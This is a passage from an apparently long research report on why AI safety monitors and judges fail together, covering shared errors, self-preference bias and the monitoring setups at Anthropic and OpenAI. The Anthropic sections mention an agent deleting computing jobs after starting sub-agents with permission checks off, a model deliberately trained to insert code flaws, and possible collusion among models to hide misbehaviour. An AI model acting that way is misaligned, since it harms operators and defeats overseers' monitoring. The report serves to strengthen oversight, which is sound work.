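|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, starting weights but not training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
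| OLMo, training text but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, neither | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

In both families, transfer drops most when moving from the same pretrained model to a different one. Sharing only the initial random weights improved transfer in Pythia but not in OLMo. Checks fine-tuned from one parent belong in the "same pretrained model" rows, where transfer was strongest.

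Tang and colleagues found that a published set of Pythia models that supposedly had different starting weights had the same ones, so they had to retrain two models themselves. Tian and colleagues found a similar fault in the code released with the 2018 work on curved paths. A team that downloads "independent" models should therefore check whether their starting weights differ.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only these frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. No single number reveals the trait, so inspecting the data one example at a time would miss it.

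Ancestry mattered less in a second kind of training, where the student generated ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students from the teacher's own parent had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities included one for each animal's name, even in text without animals. Removing the names from the comparison sharply reduced the transfer, which means that much of it was closer to ordinary imitation.

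These results matter to a team that uses one model to write or label the training data for several checks. If the checks and that model have the same parent, a bias in the model could reach all of them, even after a filter has removed every visible trace of it from the data. Choosing checks with other parents should reduce this transfer, especially if they learn from text alone, but may not prevent it.

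Nief and colleagues and Tang and colleagues measured mainly whether a student acquired a preference, such as a favourite animal. A blind spot is instead a failure to react to something, and their results don't show how readily a student would acquire one. To test this, a team could train a teacher check to ignore one kind of harm, remove every example of that harm from the data it labels, and train new checks on the remaining data. If the team used several parents and several fine-tuning seeds for each, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, it could measure how many more harmful cases get past both checks in a pair when they share a parent than when they don't.

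## Are language models from different developers more independent?

A team worried about faults inherited from a shared pretrained model can build each check on a language model from a different developer. These models are pretrained separately, and their architectures and fine-tuning usually differ too. Several large studies since 2025 have found that they still make many of the same errors. To be fair, a connected ensemble should therefore be compared with real separately built models, whose errors are far from independent.

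### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To measure similarity beyond that, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question if each chose at random according to its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is the figure for two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their wrong answers evenly. If every question has k options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, it is

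a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right and are always certain of their answers. Their chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 0.813. If they agree on 90% of questions, their CAPA is 0.46. Two models that get only 50% right have a chance agreement of 0.333, so the same 90% agreement gives them a CAPA of 0.85. The weaker pair is more alike because its models can agree on 90% of questions only by giving many of the same wrong answers.

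Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models that act as judges favour models like themselves. They had 39 models answer 8,707 hard exam questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers without seeing the official solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjustment for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple choice and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

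Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar they tended to be, as measured by CAPA. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. All these results come from multiple-choice tests, and they don't establish what makes the models alike.

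### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards and ran a regression to estimate how much each feature the models shared added to this rate of agreement.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
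| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Added by having the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by having the same base architecture | 7.6 points | – |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The last row is the sum of three of the regression's coefficients. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer, while on Hugging Face the two effects were similar in size. A developer's name can also be a poor guide to a model's origins. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

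This measure would be useless for two checks that can only flag a case or let it pass, because whenever both are wrong they give the same verdict. A hiring simulation in the same paper comes closer to measuring joint misses. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview, but when the firms used language models to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every shared rejection was an error.

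Models from 2026 show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. When three Gemini models were added, the error correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between Gemini models. On a separate set of safety comparisons, the first three models were right only 71% of the time, and their error correlation was 0.60.

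Faulty labels could explain part of the correlation among very accurate judges. Suppose 4% of the official answers are wrong, and each judge also makes random mistakes on 4% of items. The judges would then appear 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46, even though their real mistakes were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among ten open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of items, so a few bad labels made little difference. Faulty labels are less likely to explain the correlation in the safety comparisons, where the three models were much less accurate.

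### Nine judges worth two votes

The panel that Kohli found to be worth 2.18 independent votes contained nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets about how sentences relate to one another, one drawn from MNLI. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

On the MNLI items, the error correlation averaged 0.39. A majority vote of all nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges were independent, by simulating each one's votes from its own pattern of errors and allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. When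 the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with a predicted 0.02%.

Two judges from the same developer had an error correlation only 0.047 higher than two from different developers. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers: Claude with Gemini (0.60), Claude with GPT-4o (0.59), and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel's worth to 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap to independence on any dataset.

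Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items on which the annotators had disagreed, and the models may share a reasonable reading of these that most people rejected. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

For comparison, ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. To get this figure, Kohli drew labels at random from all those given for an item, so the labels were correlated only because some items are harder for people, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The language models' errors were more concentrated, with more items that nearly all the models got wrong.

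### When every model is wrong

If most members of a panel are wrong but one is right, a better way of combining their answers might still give the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured β, the share of questions that every member gets wrong. If a system always outputs one of its members' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β.

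| Task | Questions | Every model wrong | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 67 models | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 83.6% |
| Competitive programming, 18 models | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 82.5% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice, 52 models | 130 | 0 | 84.6% |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 77% |

In mathematics, β stayed well above zero even though the 67 models came from 21 developers, an unusually varied pool. The two science rows show how much the answer format matters. On the same 79 questions, the models had no joint failures when they could choose from a list, presumably because at least one model in a large pool will guess correctly. The free-response result is probably a better guide to how safety checks would perform, because a check that rarely flags anything will rarely catch a problem by chance.

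The correlations between pairs of models underpredicted these failures. A statistical model fitted to every pair's joint error rate predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.3% of the mathematics questions, less than half the observed rate. The underestimate grew with the size of the pool. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) uses a simpler statistical model of the same type to simulate 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All 14 are wrong about 5 times in 100 million if they are independent, but 1.5% of the time if their underlying correlation is 0.5. Chen's results suggest that real pools can fail together more often than such simulations predict.

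The exact values of β are uncertain. Seventeen joint failures are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best score of 83.6% is also low for current models on school competition problems, so the automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers. An error in the answer key or an overly strict grader looks the same as a failure of every model.

In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen found that errors were slightly more correlated within a developer's family than across families. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mix of easier tests, and 0.40 within and 0.38 across on a harder test.

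### Why a different family barely reduced joint errors

Gorbett and colleagues measured the benefit of pairing models from different families. They had 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights, judge claims from five datasets. This gave 498 combinations of two models and a dataset. They counted a joint error when both models accepted the same false claim, which is like two safety checks passing the same harmful case.

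Most of the verdicts come from two kinds of probe that read the models' internal activity. A mean-difference probe tests whether the activity for a claim is closer to the average for true claims or for false ones. A logistic probe is a simple classifier trained on the same activity.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mean-difference probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Both accept a false claim, mean-difference probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
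| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Both accept a false claim, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Changing model family reliably reduced the correlation but had almost no effect on the joint miss rate, because the formula for that rate also depends on how accurate each model is. Suppose both models accept 21% of false claims, which is close to the average error rate of the mean-difference probes. Reducing their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint miss rate from 10.4% to 8.7%. But if the models in the new pair each accept 24% of false claims, the joint rate is 10.5%, so the three-point loss in accuracy cancels the benefit.

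Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs. Both were less accurate than average. With them excluded, cross-family pairing lowered joint errors by about one point with mean-difference probes but did not lower them with logistic probes. Joint errors varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would learn much more by testing particular pairs than by looking at who developed the models.

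Correlation matters more for checks that are more accurate than these. If two checks each miss 5% of harmful cases, reducing their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share that both miss by about a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%. Using a model from a different family for the second check is therefore worthwhile if it is no less accurate, but it will still miss many of the same cases.

### Internal activity and contradictory answers

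Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. Reading their internal activity could then reveal a disagreement that doesn't appear in their text. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes of this activity with text outputs, after setting both methods to accept the same share of claims. Both text outputs in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, while both mean-difference probes in a pair accepted 9.1%.

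This improvement came mostly from the probes' higher accuracy. The part of the joint error rate that independent errors would produce fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The error correlation was 0.25 for text outputs and 0.28 for probes. The probes also had the advantage of being trained on labelled claims, unlike the text outputs. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that some claims, such as popular misconceptions, are hard for every model, whether its verdict is read from its text or from a probe.

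The label-free test, which catches two models accepting both a claim and its opposite, reveals only part of this shared error. It misses any case where either model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. If both also accept the true statement in 6 of those 10, the test shows a joint error rate of at least 6% but misses the other 4 shared errors.

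With text outputs, the test exposed 71% to 98% of joint errors, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to answer yes to everything. After correcting for that tendency, the test exposed 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both statements of each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. The test is less informative about better-trained checks, which teams would prefer to use, because those checks give contradictory answers less often.

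A team could apply the test to a monitor by asking separately whether an action is safe and whether it is dangerous. If two monitors each answer yes to both questions, they share an error, although the test wouldn't show whether it was a miss or a false alarm.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to find shared errors among the claims that both models accepted. It worked as well with one model's activity as with both models'. On familiar datasets, it ranked a randomly chosen shared error above a randomly chosen correct agreement 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On new datasets, this fell to 64%.

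### What a correlation of 0.77 between forecasters means

Some of the highest error correlations between models from different developers come from forecasting, but they are hard to interpret because of how researchers calculate them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, and Spiro concluded that the three models behave almost like one forecaster.

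Two models' errors can be correlated even when their forecasts are independent, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose two people answer every question with a random number between 0 and 1, chosen independently, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the random forecasts a variance of 0.083. The correlation between the two people's errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75. Two people guessing independently at random would therefore have errors almost as correlated as those of the three language models.

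The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much the shared outcome contributed. Let q be the share of events that happened, s² the variance of a model's errors, and d the difference between its average forecast for events that happened and for events that didn't. If two similar models' forecasts were unrelated apart from the outcome, their errors would have a correlation of

r₀ = q(1 − q)(1 − d)² / s²

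The variance s² is the average squared error minus the square of the average error. For GPT-4o this is 0.183 − 0.118², or 0.169. It is 0.156 for Claude and 0.162 for Gemini, so the three variances average about 0.162. Spiro does not report q or d, so the table assumes that 35% of the events happened and shows results for three values of d.

| Assumed d | Error correlation from the shared outcome alone | Correlation between forecasts for events with the same outcome |
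|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Under these assumptions, the shared outcome alone would produce between 45% and 89% of the reported figure. The last column, calculated as (0.77 − r₀)/(1 − r₀), shows that the models do forecast alike. But it doesn't measure only shared mistakes, because two forecasters who read the same evidence correctly should also agree.

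Spiro's clearer evidence of a shared fault is the models' average errors, which the correlation leaves out. All three models overestimated the events' probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so combining them would not remove that bias.

Epidemic forecasts raise the same difficulty. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combining the COVID-19 models submitted to a US forecasting hub reduced error by 34%, whereas independent, unbiased models would have reduced it by 97%. But an unexpected surge in cases adds to every model's error at once, so part of that gap may not be due to similarity between the models.

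### When differences in training help

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, avoided the problem of shared outcomes by comparing forecasts directly with one another. For an averaged forecast,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

The last term depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcome. If two models give an event probabilities of 60% and 80% and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the benefit of their disagreement.

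Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 come from three developers but gave similar forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for forecasting differed more from this group. Aitchison and colleagues then searched for the best team of five forecasts. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but excluding it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1. The sample is small and these figures have no error bars, but they suggest that some developers' models add much more to a team than others.

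Older work on image classifiers gives a clue about which differences matter. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 models with a standard ResNet-50, mostly restricting the comparison to models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet. They counted the images that exactly one of the two models got right. This number rose as the training of the two models differed more, in this order:

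1. only the random starting weights;
2. training settings, such as the learning rate;
3. the architecture;
4. the training objective, for instance learning without labels;
5. the dataset.

The ResNet-50 had 76.5% accuracy, and ALIGN, which was trained on a very different collection of images and captions, had 75.5%. Combined, they reached 83.4%. Models with different training data also had different strengths. CLIP, which also learned from captions, was better at man-made objects, while the ResNet was better at nature. These results fit Littlewood and Miller's argument for combining methods that have difficulty with different cases.

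Using language models from different developers adds little independence, possibly because the models differ mostly in the ways that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found less important. Developers use different random seeds, settings and variants of the transformer, but much of their training text comes from the same public internet, and their training objectives are similar. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on large language models, changing one factor at a time.

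Combining strong and weak models can make their errors less correlated without making the panel more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a leading commercial model and a small open-weight one had an error correlation of only 0.07, compared with 0.44 for two leading models. But the small models were wrong on about 34% of items, and the leading ones on about 11%. By the joint-miss formula, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of items, and a mixed pair on about 4.8%. The reduction is modest because the small models make so many more errors. Mixing the two groups raised the panel's effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a majority of the mixed panel.

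Chen found a similar pattern. When three models of any quality voted on hard questions, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three. When the models were about equally good, a vote among different models beat a vote among repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated answers.

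### Siblings and separately built models

Few studies measure both pairs of closely related models and pairs from different developers on the same task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* comes close. Two judges fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, with only the training seed changed, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Pairs of judges based on different models averaged 0.24. Adding the second of the two Qwen judges to the panel increased its effective number of votes by only 0.11.

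These judges were right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, the joint-miss formula implies that two siblings are both wrong on about 23% of items, two judges based on different models on 20%, and two independent judges on 14%. The siblings' rate is nine points above the rate for independent judges, but three points above the rate for separately built models, which a team could actually use. Fine-tuning with LoRA probably kept the siblings closer together than training all the weights would have, and all the judges were too inaccurate to serve as safety checks. A team choosing between siblings and models from several developers would need the same three figures for its own checks, measured on harmful cases.

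## How independent are model-based monitors, and what would make them more so?

The companies that build the most capable language models mostly monitor them with other models of their own. These monitors read the record of what an AI agent did and flag anything dangerous, and different monitors often read the same evidence. Two monitors can share a fault that makes them both miss a harmful action, and a monitor can also share the fault that led the agent to take the action.

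### Which models watch which

In its April 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two monitors that check how its staff use the model, both running on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only the agent's output, including its written reasoning, and covers most staff use of the common agent programs. The other also reads the prompt, which contains the agent's instructions and earlier steps. It covers a quarter of the exchanges in which those programs take actions, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and everything the output-only monitor flags. A second stage filters out likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 records a week. By August the prompt-reading monitor had moved to Claude Opus 4.8, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises a later company document.

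OpenAI's arrangement is similar. When the company described it in 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among its most capable models, monitored the full record of nearly all internal coding work. An OpenAI researcher added that older models also check each record.

| What they may share | Monitor and agent | Anthropic's two monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Same developer, sometimes the same model | Same model in April, two versions of Opus by August |
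| Training data | Probably much in common | The same in April |
| Evidence | The monitor reads the agent's own reasoning and actions | Both read the output, one also reads the prompt |
| Instructions | Different tasks | The same general task |

Anthropic changed its prompt-reading monitor to reason before answering, which raised its detection of synthetic dangerous records from 92% to 100%. But of seven real records that staff had picked out for recklessness or security risk, it caught five, down from six. Both versions did much worse on hard cases inside very long records. The published rates describe each monitor separately, so they don't show how often both monitors missed the same record.

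Adding monitors cannot help with activity that none of them covers. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of the harmful actions they check, and their misses are independent, but 10% of harmful actions happen where neither is running. Together they miss 10% plus 0.25% of the remaining 90%, or about 10.2%. The August blog post describes such a case. An unmonitored agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff learned of the deletion when they noticed the jobs were missing.

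A stage that every alarm has to pass also limits the monitors before it, because it can discard correct alarms. Anthropic put five records from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four. It also held back two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had mistakenly deleted jobs, although the monitor had flagged both. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed automated monitors' alarms about faulty training environments as false positives, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

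Anthropic's April update also considers whether Claude models might cooperate to hide one another's misbehaviour. Researchers spent tens of hours reading records, some chosen at random or by text search rather than by a model's score. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. Small simulated tests also showed nothing worrying, but Opus 4.6 did most of the grading, so the random samples are better evidence.

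According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor ran for five months over tens of millions of records and flagged every case that employees had separately reported. That is reassuring about the kind of misbehaviour employees notice. But if employees and the monitor miss the same subtle cases, the comparison leaves those cases out and the monitor's record still looks perfect.

### How lenient models are towards their own work

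Early studies found that language models prefer their own answers, but their methods often could not distinguish bias from a real difference in quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model should prefer its own answers when it is better than its rival.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using requirements that a program can verify, such as "no commas" or a unit test for code. They looked only at requirements an answer had failed and counted how often a judge wrongly marked them as met. Their measure is

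ratio = (share of its own failures the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures it passes)

A judge that passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of failures by other developers' models has a ratio of 1.5. The table gives this ratio for six of the twelve judges. The medical answers had no verifiable solution, so the majority verdict of five judges served as the reference.

| Judge | Following instructions | Code | Medical answers |
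|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The first column is mostly noise, with GPT-5's 1.47 having a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53. The code results are much firmer. GPT-5's ratio there is 20, even though it was also the most accurate judge of code, right on 97% of tests. The ratio is large because GPT-5 passed few of other models' failures. One plausible explanation is that a model that misreads a problem when writing the code misreads it again when checking, which would be no better than favouritism for a team relying on the check.

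Pombal and colleagues found similar leniency towards models from the judge's own family. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The improvement came mostly from including accurate judges and less from the variety of families.

Other results differ by task. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges did, even without knowing who had written it. Showing the writers' names slightly reduced the effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference for any of three answer generators, with differences of at most 0.035 standard deviations. A team therefore can't assume that using a related judge adds a fixed amount of bias, and has to measure the bias on its own task.

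How a team presents an action to the monitor can matter as much as which model it chooses. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same action in two formats. The fresh format presented the action as material to assess in a new conversation, while the follow-up format presented it as something the model had just done and then asked for a rating. Models rated a working code patch above a broken one 99% of the time in the fresh format, 92% when they rated their own patches as a follow-up, and 89% when they wrote and rated a patch in a single reply. In one test, the follow-up format made a monitor five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the fresh format and 0 in the follow-up format.

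Neither telling a model in words that it had written the patch nor giving it more room to reason made much difference. The effect also mostly disappeared in the coding tests when the patch came from another model. A team that tests its monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions would therefore measure 99% in testing but get about 90% in use. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is uncertain. Copying the record into a new conversation is an easy remedy, though it takes some extra computation because the monitor can no longer reuse the agent's processing of the same text.

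### Seven alignment techniques and what would defeat them

Monitors are only one layer of protection, and the training methods that make a model safe could share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, first posted in October 2025, examined seven such techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer.
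- **AI feedback:** a model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to a trait such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
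- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into easy ones for AI helpers, and a new model learns from the combined result.

For each technique, they asked whether seven conditions would give it a real chance of failing. They answered by arguing from the literature rather than running experiments.

| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
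| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
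| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | – |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same weaknesses here, and human feedback shares all of them except vulnerability to collusion. These three techniques are also the easiest to add to current training, so a developer that combines the easiest techniques gets the least variety. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, which is why Dung and Mai recommend more work on combining them.

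The table can't be turned into a joint failure rate. A mark means only that failure is a real possibility, and two techniques at risk from the same condition might still fail on different occasions. The conditions also differ in kind, since a developer's refusal to pay for a technique keeps it from being used, whereas collusion defeats a technique in use. Some marks are debatable. The table lists iterated amplification as not at risk from deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write that its helpers may be prone to both. They also call extreme ability a failure mode for Scientist AI, which the table leaves open. They describe the analysis as exploratory and leave out monitoring, so it provides no direct evidence of how two monitors would fail. A similar table for monitors would be useful as a list of conditions to test.

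### Other parents and other data

The most obvious way to reduce joint misses is to base the second check on a separately pretrained model. Separate pretraining helped the reward-model ensembles more than new fine-tuning seeds did, but models from different developers still share many errors.

Pretraining a new model only to serve as a check would be extremely expensive. Most teams would instead use another developer's model, which may be less accurate or require them to send confidential records to a competitor. Teams can run open-weight models on their own machines, but the best of these are some months behind the leading commercial models.

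Replacing a judge with a less accurate one can be worthwhile if the new judge's errors are less correlated with those of the remaining judge. The two sibling Qwen judges had an error correlation of about 0.375, while judges built on different models averaged 0.24. By the joint-miss formula, two siblings that each miss 5% of harmful cases would both miss 2.0%. At the lower correlation, replacing one sibling with an outside check keeps the joint rate at or below 2.0% as long as the outside check misses no more than about 9.7%, almost twice the sibling's rate. These correlations come from fairly inaccurate judges, so a team should use its own figures in the formula.

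Training monitors on different data addresses their reliance on the same cues more directly, and among image classifiers it had a larger effect than changing the seed, settings or architecture. Splitting one dataset in two helps less because both halves contain the same cues. The main drawback of using different data is that it requires more examples. Known cases of dangerous AI behaviour are scarce, so dividing them between two checks may weaken both.

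### Training members to disagree

Ordinary training doesn't push ensemble members to use different cues. Two methods from 2022 do, by penalising agreement on unlabelled cases. They are useful when the labelled data isn't enough to determine which of several cues is the right one. For example, one check might respond to the names of dangerous substances and another to stated wishes to hurt someone. Both may fit the training set equally well but give different answers on unlabelled requests that contain only one of those cues.

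DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* by Lee, Yao and Finn, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, to minimise

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σ R(fᵢ)

L is the ordinary loss of head fᵢ on labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on unlabelled data, which is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. R keeps each head's mix of answers close to the expected mix, so that a head can't make I zero by always giving the same answer. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. A few extra labels then show which head to keep.

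D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, trains separate networks one after another. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of harm that the finished network and the new one give to an unlabelled case, the new network pays the penalty

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

D-BAT's penalty is 2.35 when both networks give the same class a probability of 0.95, and 0.10 when one gives it 0.95 and the other 0.05. In one experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph that was harder to classify, and both parts indicated the class. Networks trained in the ordinary way relied on the digit, but with suitable unlabelled images the second D-BAT network learned to use the photograph.

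Both methods depend heavily on the unlabelled cases, because neither penalty distinguishes shared mistakes from shared correct answers. If half the unlabelled cases are harmful and two checks classify every case correctly, their mutual information is at its maximum, and so is the DivDis penalty. D-BAT risks the opposite extreme, where two checks disagree on every case. Exactly one check then flags each case, so a team that acts on any flag would catch every harmful case but also block every harmless one.

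The unlabelled set therefore needs cases in which the suspected cues predict different labels, and collecting them requires some idea of what those cues are. Rewarding disagreement without such cases is risky, as it was for the language models whose extra disagreement consisted mostly of new errors. DivDis is also limited as a source of redundant checks because its heads share the rest of the network, so none of them can respond to a detail that the shared part discards. The extra training takes little compute compared with pretraining.

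### Giving each check different evidence

Two excellent monitors will miss the same harmful action if it looks the same as a harmless one in the record they read. If 2% of harmful actions leave a record identical to that of harmless work, any number of monitors reading that record will miss at least that 2%, unless they also flag the harmless work. Another source of evidence can lower this limit, although better models and new parent models can't. For example, a log of network traffic might show a file leaving the company that the agent left out of its report.

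Anthropic's April update describes a model that the company's researchers deliberately trained to put flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The pre-release audit, which tests how a model behaves in constructed situations, didn't detect this, but the monitoring that reads records of the model's actions did. This is a single artificial case, but it illustrates how one check can catch what another misses when the two look at different things. In its advice to outside evaluators, Anthropic now asks for continuous monitoring of a model's thinking, actions and network activity.

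*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found in tests on payment approvals that monitors reading the same source tended to fail together, and that separate sources and a fixed rule engine helped.

However, each check may become weaker. A monitor that reads only the output lacks the context of the prompt, so it may raise more false alarms or miss an action that is harmful only in light of the instructions. The team also has to collect and protect several kinds of records. A sensible compromise is to give one monitor everything and give another a source the agent can't write to.

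### Relying on enough models being safe

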